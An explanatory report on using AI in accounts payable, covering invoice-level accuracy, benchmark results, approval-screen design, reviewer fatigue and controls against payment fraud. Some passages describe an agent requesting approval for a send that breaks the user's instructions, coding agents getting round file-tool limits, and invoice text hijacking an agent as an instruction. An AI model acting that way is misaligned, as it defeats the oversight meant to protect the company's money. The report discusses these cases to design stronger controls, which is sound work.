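BILL's claim of about 99% accuracy applies to fields, and accuracy per invoice can be lower. If an invoice has ten fields and the AI gets each right 99% of the time, with errors falling independently, 90.4% of invoices are entirely right. That would leave about 960 of the pump maker's 10,000 invoices with at least one error. If the errors were instead concentrated on badly scanned invoices, with all ten fields wrong on each, the number would be 100. The company can't work out how many invoices contain errors from field accuracy alone, so it has to count them.

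Even that count treats a wrong bank account like a misspelt description, though the wrong account can send the whole payment to a stranger and the misspelling may cost nothing. Lonkar sorts fields into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical, and proves that an average can hide a failure in the fields that matter. For example, software that reads nine fields perfectly but always gets the bank account wrong scores 90%, higher than software that reads all ten with 89% accuracy. The framework therefore sets a maximum error rate for each critical field, and the software must stay within every limit before it may process invoices alone.

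### How often AI gets accounting work wrong

Published tests mostly report error rates well above the 1% to 3% in the worked cases, though the tasks are usually harder than processing a routine invoice. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a March 2026 test by DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software. The best of 19 general-purpose models scored 77.3% on 101 tasks. A model could score 92% at choosing the account for a bank charge but only 30% to 40% at writing a journal entry with exact debits and credits.

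Woosung Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer, later reported a top score of 79.2%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.7. The two accounts differ on the old GPT-4, which scored 19.8% in one and 39.8% in the other. DualEntry also sells a specialised alternative to general-purpose models, which gives it a commercial reason to publish low scores for them.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, followed in July. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set in ten invented companies. Mercor, which builds AI benchmarks, and Ramp, a finance software company, produced the test, so it isn't wholly independent, but neither made the models tested. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 58.6% on data entry, which includes posting suppliers' bills. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more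 than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. A task had about 14 criteria on average, so a model could meet most of them and still fail the task, just as one wrong field makes an invoice wrong.

Newer models still misread numbers. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents had to find one figure in an archive of scanned financial records. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. In most failures, the agent gave a wrong number, often off by a single digit, which on an invoice could mean a wrong amount or account number. Searching an archive of scans is harder than reading one clean PDF, so these results overstate the risk for most invoices.

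Checking that an invoice's subtotal, tax and total agree doesn't require AI. Ordinary software can add the figures and catch every mismatch, provided it has the right numbers, whereas the six models tested in *FinBalance* (2026) flagged and correctly named the problem in 60% of attempts. A company buying AI to screen invoices should ask what share of faulty ones it flags. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores that share separately from overall accuracy in its invoice-screening task, because a missed fault is the costly error.

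People may do worse than AI on some of this work. Whitehouse and colleagues compared six language models with lawyers and billing staff on 50 legal invoices, using the judgment of nine experienced reviewers as the standard. On whether to approve or dispute an invoice, the best models scored 92% and experienced lawyers scored 72%. On a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, the best model scored 81% for individual charges and the best group of people scored 43%.

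The comparison gave the models some advantages. The researchers refined the instructions for each model, while people had one pass and lacked the case background they would normally have. The experts often disagreed about why a charge broke the rules. The researchers also work for Onit, which sells software for this task. Applying written billing rules is different from finding out whether 20 missing seals ever arrived. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person is right whenever they disagree with the AI.

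None of these tests measures errors on routine invoices from a supplier that the software has handled for years. That error rate should be lower, but the pump maker has to measure it. If the AI's error rate on $500 invoices were 26%, the same as GPT-4o's on Kumar's fields, reviewing each invoice would gain an average of $7.80, more than the $4 it costs.

### Which cases to give to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how to divide cases between AI and people. In the first experiment, 1,501 members of the public judged whether statements were true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, and could search the web. When the AI was fairly sure, with an estimate below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

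The second experiment compared ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. Accuracy was 72.3% when people saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves. It rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was sure about and people decided the rest. That was about 1.6 percentage points higher than when the AI decided every case.

People did worse on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated true and false as equally likely.

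Hiding the AI's estimate made almost no difference on uncertain cases, where accuracy was 74.7%. The pump maker would therefore probably lose little by trying Huang, Xiao and Wang's procedure on its low-confidence invoices, with clerks choosing an account first, though the experiment did not involve coding invoices.

Agarwal and colleagues later used their earlier data on how people respond to estimate what would happen with a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of cases between people and the model still gave people 13.9%, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but involving them raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

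Accuracy alone is less and less of a reason to have people review the average item. But the experiments count every mistake equally, while one invoice error can cost $50 and another $20,000. Clerks can also phone the warehouse for information the AI may not have. The pump maker can use the AI's confidence to decide which small invoices to review, but should send large ones to a person even when the AI is confident.

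### A level of autonomy for each step

The levels below are judgments based on the rule and its exceptions. They assume that the company has tested the software on its own invoices. A company with good error counts could justify different levels.

| Step | Defensible level of autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing invoice data | AI alone above a threshold for each critical field; a person checks the rest | A misread amount can cause a wrong payment, while a misread description rarely costs anything |
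| Checking totals and duplicates | Ordinary software alone for exact checks; AI flags near-duplicates for a person | Fixed rules do arithmetic reliably, but a stray hyphen can defeat an exact duplicate check |
| Coding small invoices from regular suppliers | AI alone above a threshold, with a person checking the first few after any change | Accountants can correct a wrong account, but the same error may repeat every month |
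| Coding new suppliers' invoices and long-lasting equipment | AI suggests; a person decides | The AI has little history to work from, and recording equipment as an expense can distort several years' accounts |
| Three-way match within set tolerances | Software alone | The invoice agrees with two separate records |
| Resolving exceptions | AI proposes a solution; a person decides | The answer may depend on facts outside the system, such as what actually arrived |
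| Approving an invoice | A person decides, with evidence gathered by AI; small invoices that match an approved order may pass automatically | The manager knows whether the company wanted the purchase, and has already agreed to it if there is an approved order |
| Adding suppliers or changing bank details | AI gathers documents; a person verifies them and decides | Fraudsters target this step, and one wrong account can misdirect many payments |
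| Assembling a payment batch | AI alone | No money moves until someone approves the batch |
| Releasing payment | A person decides | The company may be unable to recover the money afterwards |
| Posting to the ledger | AI alone for approved, routine invoices; a person handles unusual entries | Accountants can reverse an entry, and reconciliation reveals many errors |
| Reconciliation | AI matches clear items; a person investigates the differences | An unexplained difference may be the first sign of an earlier error or a fraud |

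## Designing the approval of an invoice

Once a company knows which invoices a person must approve, it has to decide what that person is approving. A single "Approve" button can cover both whether the company ordered and received the goods and whether the matching and coding are correct.

### Two questions for two people

The budget holder, the manager whose budget pays for the purchase, can answer the first question. At the pump maker, the head of production knows why she wanted 120 seals and can ask the warehouse to count them. She has no particular reason to know which account they belong in. An accountant knows that, but can't tell from a PDF whether anybody wanted the seals. If both see the same invoice and the same approval button, each may assume that the other has checked the part they can't judge.

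Separating the questions also lets the company drop the ones it has already answered. The head of production approved the order for the seals, so she only needs to find out whether the last 20 have arrived. But when a lawyer's bill has no purchase order, the manager who hired the lawyer may be the only person who can confirm that the work was done and that the price matches what was agreed, so the screen should include both questions.

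CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, a collection of finance leaders' opinions, says that an approver has to understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who oversee AI should not benefit from approving its output. A clerk who gets a bonus for each invoice cleared does benefit, but the company can change the bonus. The incentive is harder to remove for a head of production whose supplier won't ship more seals until it gets paid, because she is also the person who knows about the purchase. The company can at least have the warehouse record the deliveries.

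### What evidence to show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an approval screen needs to show. In its opening example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice lines into a file and requests permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains the raw lines.

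Eighty volunteers, each using one of four screens, approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, some of them about procurement. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
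| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen only rearranged that information. It put the user's original instruction at the top, followed by the exact action, one sentence about its combined effect, and links to the evidence. Its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. When a problem depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so a finance team shouldn't expect the same percentages.

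For the seals, the sentence about the effect could read "The supplier is asking for $5,400, and the seals received are worth $4,500." Ordinary software can calculate that from the order and the warehouse record, without relying on the agent's account of its work. The sentence also leaves the judgment to the approver, as Hossain's screen did, whereas the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin's study seem to have made people more confident in wrong answers. The software can still miss problems. Hossain's monitoring system detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and approvers would see no warning about the rest.

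Many screens for checking captured data show the invoice beside the extracted fields, but comparing the two by eye is a weak check. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter data once, enter it twice, or enter it and check it visually. Visual checking left 30 times more errors than double entry, according to *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on number entry design.

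The pump maker could use a form of double data entry for its largest invoices. A clerk would type the total from the PDF before seeing the AI's figure, and the software would compare the two. This would keep her from simply agreeing with the AI, although the comparison would miss an error if both misread a smudged digit the same way.

ApprovalMax's agent highlights what differs from a supplier's history, which directs the approver's attention to a few facts. Suppose the seals supplier normally bills for 60 seals, but this invoice is for 120 because the approver ordered 120. A warning about the quantity would waste her time. The screen should highlight only differences that the order doesn't explain, such as a higher price. Even then, a new supplier has no history to compare with, and a fraudster who closely copies last month's invoice will trigger no warning.

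### How much approval people can do

If the pump maker's staff spend three minutes on each of 500 daily invoices, they need 25 hours of work a day, or just over three people doing nothing else. At thirty seconds each, they need four hours and ten minutes, but thirty seconds is too short to phone the warehouse. Hossain's volunteers took about thirty seconds per decision on the two fullest screens and still approved a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests.

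If the company sends only 150 invoices a day to people, it can allow more time for each invoice. Split among 15 budget holders, that is ten invoices and half an hour of review per person each day, and nobody has to make 150 decisions in a row.

Long queues can lead people to stop reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who used AI agents described giving up reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, describes users who respond to frequent prompts by approving everything blindly or switching approval off.

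*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that sending more items to a reviewer who is getting tired can make oversight worse. The paper modelled fatigue rather than measuring it in people. Its simulated reviewer catches every dangerous item up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a reviewer who stayed reliable for 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the software referred every action to the reviewer. The lowest share was 22%, when it referred 72% of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumed decline in the reviewer's reliability.

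In the model, extra reviews do harm by pushing risky invoices further down the queue. A reviewer would catch an error in the 40th invoice of the day but have only a 20% chance of catching one in the 100th. Routine invoices added after the risky ones would do no harm. The pump maker can therefore put the invoices with the highest expected loss first, which has almost no downside even if real people tire differently.

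Turan excludes areas where the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as banking fraud, because a company can measure the performance of people and software there directly. Many invoice errors are like this, since a supplier's statement will show an overpayment. The pump maker could use seeded errors to test whether its own clerks miss more late in the day. If they do, it could rotate people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests.

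### When the AI's suggestion appears

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

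When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of workers who followed it from 64% to 48%. The share who identified the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among workers with no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Based on those averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. If the same changes applied to the pump maker's 10,000 monthly invoices, with 2% wrong, staff would correct 38 more errors but change about 490 more correct results to wrong ones. The five-point fall may be chance, and results from pictures of meals may not apply to invoices. Still, the pump maker should use forcing only for invoices that are unusually likely to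 be wrong or expensive to get wrong.

Forcing has other drawbacks. Workers found the forced versions more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average. Spending thirty extra seconds on each of the 500 invoices would take over four hours a day, but doing so for only 20 difficult ones would take ten minutes.

An approver who decides before seeing the AI's advice may still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge invented criminal cases. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. The first group then saw the wrong advice and could reconsider. Only 43.2% made the right final decision, against 34.2% of people who had seen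 the advice from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The software should save the accountant's answer before showing the AI's suggestion. If she assigns an invoice to production materials and the AI then suggests office supplies, a second accountant could settle the disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI. If the first accountant can overwrite her answer, the company may lose most of the benefit of asking her first.

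Results elsewhere are mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only if the AI is wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

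The approver should also be able to answer "I can't confirm this". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit uncertainty once they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong. The option is probably most useful if it appears before the AI's suggestion.

### Approving an exception, rejecting and waiting

Requiring a reason for approving an exception makes the approver think about why the company should pay despite the failed check. The reason should be a fact that someone else can verify, such as "The other 20 seals arrived this morning, delivery note attached" rather than "OK per production". Huang and colleagues propose that accountants explain which AI advice they accepted and which they rejected, but warn that mandatory checks can become a formality. If approvers have to give a reason for every routine invoice,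 they will paste the same one each time.

No published study seems to have tested any of these designs with invoice approvers: showing source documents beside the fields, having approvers answer before they see the AI's answer, highlighting differences, or requiring reasons. The evidence on visual checking comes from students entering data, and the evidence on answering first comes from members of the public, online workers and doctors. Highlighting differences and requiring reasons are used or proposed in finance, but are supported mainly by reasoning.

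Rejecting an invoice should not take much more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection opens a form with six compulsory fields, a busy manager has a reason to approve. She also needs options besides approving and rejecting, such as paying part of the invoice, asking the warehouse about it or passing it to the person who placed the order.

A rejection has to stop the payment, whichever route the AI takes. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the limits on a coding agent's file tools did not cover commands it could run another way. An invoicing agent could similarly get around a rejection by re-entering the invoice under a new number. The accounting system should therefore block the invoice itself. Approval should also lapse if the amount, supplier or bank account changes, because the manager approved a different payment.

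The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Silence should never count as approval, but an invoice that waits indefinitely can lead to a late fee or a stopped delivery. The pump maker could send a reminder after two working days and pass the invoice to a deputy after four, or sooner if payment is nearly due. The deputy needs to know about the purchase and have the authority to approve it.

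### The same invoice on two screens

A poor screen for the seals invoice might show the head of production this:

> Invoice from seals supplier: $5,400. AI review complete. Confidence: 96%.
>
> Approve | Reject

She can't see that 20 seals are missing. She also can't tell whether the 96% refers to the supplier's name, the account or the decision to pay. Rejecting the whole invoice would also be wrong, because the company does owe $4,500.

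A better screen asks her the one question that remains:

> Have the other 20 seals arrived?
>
> You ordered 120 seals at $45. The warehouse has recorded 100, worth $4,500. The supplier is asking for $5,400.
>
> Open: purchase order | warehouse record | invoice
>
> Pay $4,500 and hold $900 | Pay in full and attach proof of delivery | Dispute the invoice | I can't confirm

The system does not preselect an answer. A separate screen shows the accountant that the AI suggested booking the invoice to office supplies, although the supplier's last 11 invoices were booked to production materials. Approval limits apply to the full $5,400, even if the company pays it in two parts.

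### Signs of ceremonial approval

An approval is ceremonial when someone gives it without making the check it stands for. The approval log can reveal several signs:

- One person approves dozens of invoices with a single click.
- Approvals take a few seconds, or less time than the invoice takes to open.
- Approvals bunch together just before a payment deadline.
- The approver never opens the order or delivery record, even for an exception.
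- The same reason appears on many unrelated exceptions.
- An approver never rejects anything, asks a question or answers "I can't confirm".
- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or complex invoices take no longer than simple ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists both as signs of waning attention.

None of these proves carelessness. A manager may approve a monthly rent bill in five seconds because she knows the amount. A clean record can also be luck. If 2% of invoices are wrong and an approver catches 54% of the errors, she should reject about 1.1% of invoices, but she would still have a one in five chance of rejecting none out of 150. For 500 invoices, the chance is about one in 230, so by then somebody should look at how she works.

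Before blaming the approver, the company should look at her queue and her screen. If it sets a minimum review time instead, people may leave the invoice open while they do something else. The company should also be careful about treating a long run of approvals as a reason to let the AI do more. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

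## Releasing payments and changing supplier bank details

Payment release needs stricter control than coding or matching because payments are harder to reverse. An accountant can reverse a coding error with one entry, but to recover money from a stranger's bank account, the company needs help from at least one other bank and perhaps the police, and the stranger may already have moved the money.

A change to a supplier's bank details redirects every later payment. Suppose a fraudster persuades a pump maker to replace its seals supplier's account number with his own. The next invoice is genuine, the seals have arrived and the price is right, so the head of production has every reason to approve it. The three-way match doesn't check which account will be paid. If the supplier sends a $5,400 invoice every month and complains after the second missing payment, the fraudster has $10,800, and the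 company may still owe the supplier the same amount.

### What fraud costs and how much companies recover

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal takes over or imitates a trusted email account to obtain a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Losses in 2024 were $2.77 billion. These figures include some individuals, such as home buyers tricked into wiring money to a false account, and exclude victims who didn't report the fraud.

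The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 people who manage their organisations' cash and bank accounts. In 2025, 76% of the organisations experienced attempted or actual payment fraud. Of those, 33% reported manipulated instructions for electronic payments and 26% reported invoice fraud, while only 3% named an insider. Paper cheques were still the most common target, and controls on bank details do little to protect them.

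Many victims recover only part of their money. In the survey, 30% of organisations that experienced fraud recovered more than three quarters of their losses, and 20% recovered nothing. Among those with annual revenue below $1 billion, 24% recovered nothing and another 24% recovered less than a tenth.

The FBI's figures look better. Its recovery team asks banks to freeze stolen money, and in 2025 banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. But that $1.16 billion equals only about 6% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, and victims may still have to wait for frozen money. Recovery also depends partly on luck. When a city government office in Oregon fell for a fraudulent request in April 2025, its bank recalled a $6 million wire because another victim had reported the same receiving account a month earlier.

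### Changing a supplier's bank details

Requests to change bank details often come by email, and a fraudulent one can look exactly like a real one. The pump maker could handle each request in four steps:

1. Hold the change. The clerk records the request but leaves the old account in the supplier master file. Any payment due in the meantime goes to the old account or waits.
2. Call a number already on file. The clerk takes it from the supplier master file and ignores any number in the request or on a recent invoice. She asks the supplier to read out the new account number, because a busy person may say yes to whatever she reads out.
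3. Have a second person confirm. This person looks up the phone number independently, checks that nobody has changed it recently, and compares the new account number with the record of the call. The system accepts the new account only after this confirmation.
4. Delay the first payment. The company notifies the supplier's existing contacts of the change and waits five working days before paying the new account. If the request was false, the real supplier has time to object.

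One case in AFP's survey shows why the source of the phone number matters. A fraudster posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable team called the number in his email to confirm them. The call didn't expose the fraud, but the system failed to update the details correctly, so the payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company wired the money, but it came back because his account couldn't accept wires.

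In another case, a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox. His fake invoices passed every approval step, and someone entered his new bank account before the treasury department could confirm it. Emailing the supplier's usual address to check the change would not have helped, since the fraudster was reading the replies.

Respondents gave their highest rating to calling an authorised contact on a number from official records, with 63% considering this control very effective. That figure reflects their opinion, not a measured catch rate. The call can still fail if a fraudster first gets the phone number on record changed and then requests the bank change a month later, so the company should verify changes to contact details in the same way.

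The procedure costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. If it takes two people half an hour in total, it costs $24 at the pump maker's rate of $48 an hour. If it stops 90% of false requests, and each would otherwise cost $10,800, it pays for itself when more than about one request in 400 is false. A low rate of false requests is not a reason to stop calling, because fraudsters would probably send more requests to a company that stopped.

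AI can help by recognising a request to change bank details, opening a task and blocking an old invoice template from overwriting the supplier's record. It shouldn't supply the phone number for verifying the request, because it might copy the number from a fraudulent email. An AI agent can also mistake text inside an invoice for an instruction, so the agent that reads invoices should not be able to change bank details or release money. The company has to enforce this through the agent's access rights in the accounting system and at the bank, because a misled agent may ignore a written instruction.

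### What the payment rules require

Nacha sets the rules for the ACH network, through which US banks exchange electronic payments in batches. Since 20 March 2026, its new fraud-monitoring rules have covered all banks that originate ACH payments and the largest businesses that send them. Since 22 June, they have covered every business that sends ACH payments, including one the size of the pump maker.

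Each business must have procedures "reasonably intended" to identify payments that are unauthorised or that someone obtained under false pretences, such as by lying about who owns the receiving account. It must review these procedures at least once a year. Banks that receive payments have a similar duty, and may look for signs such as an unusually large payment into a new account.

The rules don't require a company to screen every payment or to check payments before processing them, although Nacha acknowledges that checking beforehand offers the best chance of preventing fraud. A company may exempt payments it considers very low risk, but it can't decide that it needs no monitoring at all. The rules don't change who is liable for losses, and they apply only to ACH payments, whereas AFP found that wire transfers were the method most often used in email fraud.

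Banks may describe the rules more strictly than Nacha does. Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* (2026) says businesses must validate payment instructions and have strong procedures for account changes, whereas Nacha gives controls on such changes as an example of a suitable procedure. The pump maker should ask what its own bank expects.

A payee-name check compares the name on a payment with the name on the receiving account. Nacha's rules don't require it. EU law has required euro-area banks to offer it for euro transfers since October 2025, but businesses can opt out for payments they submit in batches, which is how accounts payable departments usually submit them. The check would catch a fraudster who passes off his personal account as the seals supplier's, but it may miss one who has registered a company with a nearly identical name, so it doesn't replace the phone call.

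### Whether more approvers make payments safer

After a fraud or an expensive mistake, a company may add another approver. Suppose each approver misses 30% of wrong payments. If they work independently, two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and three miss 2.7%. If the second and third copy the first one's decision, the three still miss 30%.

Even approvers who make up their own minds may miss the same errors because they look at the same screen. Suppose 10% of wrong payments look correct to everyone, because the screen leaves out the fact that would reveal the problem. For each approver to miss 30% overall, they must miss about 22% of the remaining errors. A third approver then helps much less:

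| Number of approvers | Errors missed if approvers are independent | Errors missed if 10% are invisible to everyone | Errors missed if later approvers follow the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 14.4% | 30% |
| Three | 2.7% | 11.0% | 30% |

Under the middle assumption, even ten approvers would miss 10%. Changing the screen would do more than adding people.

Each approver may also check less carefully because someone else is checking. If two approvers each independently miss 55% of errors, about 30% get past both, so the company would be paying two people for the protection it could get from one who misses 30%.

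### Two mistakes at Citi

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $900 million of its own money, including the full principal of the loan.

According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, three people let the payment through. Citibank's loan software treated the transaction as a full repayment, so staff had to direct the principal to an internal account to keep it inside the bank. To do this, they had to change three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The person who prepared the payment changed only "principal", mistakenly believing that was enough. A second person checked the entry and a more senior third person approved it, and both made the same mistake.

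The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning seemed normal. All three had checked the settings with the same wrong idea of how the software worked. A line comparing the $8 million due with the $900 million about to leave would have exposed the error even to someone who didn't understand the three fields.

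Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, after the money had gone. According to the law firm Choate, some lenders returned about $385 million, while others refused to return more than $500 million. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* (2022) reports that in September 2022 an appeals court overturned a ruling in favour of the lenders who had refused. Citibank had settled with all ten of them by that December, more than two years after the payment.

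The other mistake involved a much larger number but did less harm. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*. A sanctions check had blocked four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

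A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error. Gandel and Franklin don't report what that official compared the amount with. Ninety minutes after the bank posted the transaction, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the mistake. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee caught the error by seeing its effect on the balances, while the first two dealt with the transaction itself. In the Revlon case, Citibank noticed its mistake only after the lenders had received the money. Comparing a payment with its effect on balances is most useful before release, when the company can still stop the money. Ordinary software with a fixed limit could also have rejected the $81 trillion, since no customer payment is that large.

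### Giving each releaser a different check

If the pump maker pays its 500 daily invoices separately, a releaser who spends a minute on each payment needs more than eight hours a day. Two releasers who each glance at the full list will probably miss the same things, so the company should give them different questions to answer.

One releaser compares the batch with the approved invoices. The number of payments and the total should agree, and the software should list any payment that has no approved invoice, duplicates an earlier payment or is much larger than usual for that supplier. The other releaser checks the bank accounts receiving the money. The software shows her new suppliers and any account that has changed since the last payment, and she opens the record of the phone call confirming each one. At five minutes each, she can check six such accounts in half an hour.

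The two approvers do not see each other's decisions until both have recorded their own. Each uses a personal login, and both approvals lapse if the batch changes afterwards, as invoice approvals do. The software also compares the final payment file with the batch to check that the bank will receive the payments they approved.

Urgent payments need particular care, because a fraudster may claim that a delivery will stop unless the company pays today. AFP recommends setting standard payment times and examining emergency payments closely. The pump maker can let the finance director speed up an approval, but she shouldn't be able to skip the phone call.

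### Letting AI release small payments

There is a reasonable case for letting AI release small payments. The company has already accepted that routine $500 invoices aren't worth the cost of a review. If people release the payments without checking them, their approval adds nothing. A cap on payment size also works every time, whereas two people at Citigroup let $81 trillion through. Releasers who no longer see hundreds of small payments can give more attention to the large ones.

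A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that may release up to $500 at a time could send $490 to the same fraudster 100 times, for a loss of $49,000. The company also needs a daily limit for each supplier and for all payments together. So that a fault in the agent can't raise the overall limit, the bank should enforce it, or the company can pay from a separate account that holds only one day's allowance.

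The savings may also be small. Suppose 200 of the pump maker's daily payments are under $500 and average $250. The daily limit would have to be $50,000 for the AI to release them all. People would still release the larger payments, so the company might save a quarter of an hour a day. That is five hours, or $240, over a month of 20 working days. Sending twelve average payments to the wrong account would cost $3,000, more than a year's savings. A fault that misdirected the full daily limit would cost more than 17 years' savings.

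For the pump maker, the case against letting an agent release payments is stronger. An agent like Coupa's, which assembles the batch and leaves the release to someone else, already saves most of the work. A company that sends payments throughout the day might save much more work by letting the agent release them, because its staff would otherwise have to approve each one as it came up.

Such a company could start with approved invoices from suppliers it has paid for at least a year, whose bank details haven't changed in the past 90 days. It should still send a random share of these payments to a person before release, and compare the rest with the bank's records the same day. If the comparison takes two days, the company could lose two days' allowance before anyone notices, so the cap should allow for that delay.

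## Steering the system by rules, limits and corrections

One way to steer an agent is to cap the payments it may release each day. The cap applies to every payment until someone changes it. The pump maker can also steer its AI through instructions, thresholds, supplier lists and corrections, and can stop it if necessary.

### The means of steering

Most companies have a written policy on paying invoices, and a manager can turn it into instructions for the AI. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes how the person supervising the agent can also give it further instructions as it works. But people who write policies rely on colleagues to work out what the policy leaves unstated. "Refer unusual invoices to the controller" works among clerks who have seen thousands of invoices, but an agent has to guess what counts as unusual. The pump maker should name things the software can check,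 such as a price more than 5% above the order or an account it has never used for that supplier. Policies can also contain contradictions. If one rule is to pay electricity bills promptly and another is to hold any invoice without a purchase order, the agent may follow either.

Some products learn a procedure from a demonstration. Accounting Today's *With AI doing more work, reviewing becomes paramount* describes one from Apprentice, whose users record themselves doing a task while explaining each step aloud. The product turns the recording into an automation that runs on fixed rules, so the results are consistent. It would also repeat any bad habits in the recording, and a recording made in March won't include the entries a clerk makes only at year end.

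Emett lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting. A company can set a confidence threshold carefully and later loosen it through small changes that each look reasonable. Suppose 7,000 of the pump maker's invoices pass the threshold each month and 35 of them (0.5%) are wrong. The review queue is long, so the manager lowers the threshold slightly and another 250 pass. The software was less sure of these, and ten (4%) are wrong. The error rate among all passing invoices rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the change seems harmless, but twelve changes of that size would empty the queue. The manager should check the error rate among the extra 250 and compare the new threshold with the last one the company tested, not with last month's.

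A spending limit sets an amount and what it applies to, such as $5,000 per invoice or $20,000 per supplier per month. Anything above the limit stops or goes to someone more senior. People can get around a limit by splitting an invoice, as is well known, but a limit can also fail because nobody specified the currency. A limit of 5,000 would stop an invoice for 6,000 yen, which is roughly $40, and pass one for 4,900 Kuwaiti dinars, which is about $16,000. Emett describes a shared services centre that was using AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. A wrong currency conversion setting turned several matches into exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days.

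The pump maker can also keep a list of suppliers whose invoices always go to a person, whatever their confidence score. It might include new suppliers, those in a dispute and those that have overcharged before. Microsoft builds in a stricter control for suppliers that its agent creates. The agent blocks each new record, and the company can't process the supplier's invoices until a person unblocks it. If a supplier is in the master file twice and only one record is on the list, invoices under the other record skip this check. A list of 400 suppliers becomes another review queue, and lists tend to grow because adding a name is easy and nobody wants to be blamed for removing a supplier that later overcharges.

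Lists that switch warnings off are riskier. Suppose the pump maker's landlord bills the same amount every month and each bill triggers a duplicate warning, so a clerk turns that warning off for him. If he later bills twice by mistake, the software won't flag it. Emett recommends putting an expiry date on such rules, which at least makes someone decide whether to renew them.

### Corrections, and what they leave out

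Corrections steer the software by adding to the history it learns from. Microsoft says its agent makes fewer suggestions for companies with little history. If the history is full of mistakes, the suggestions will presumably repeat them.

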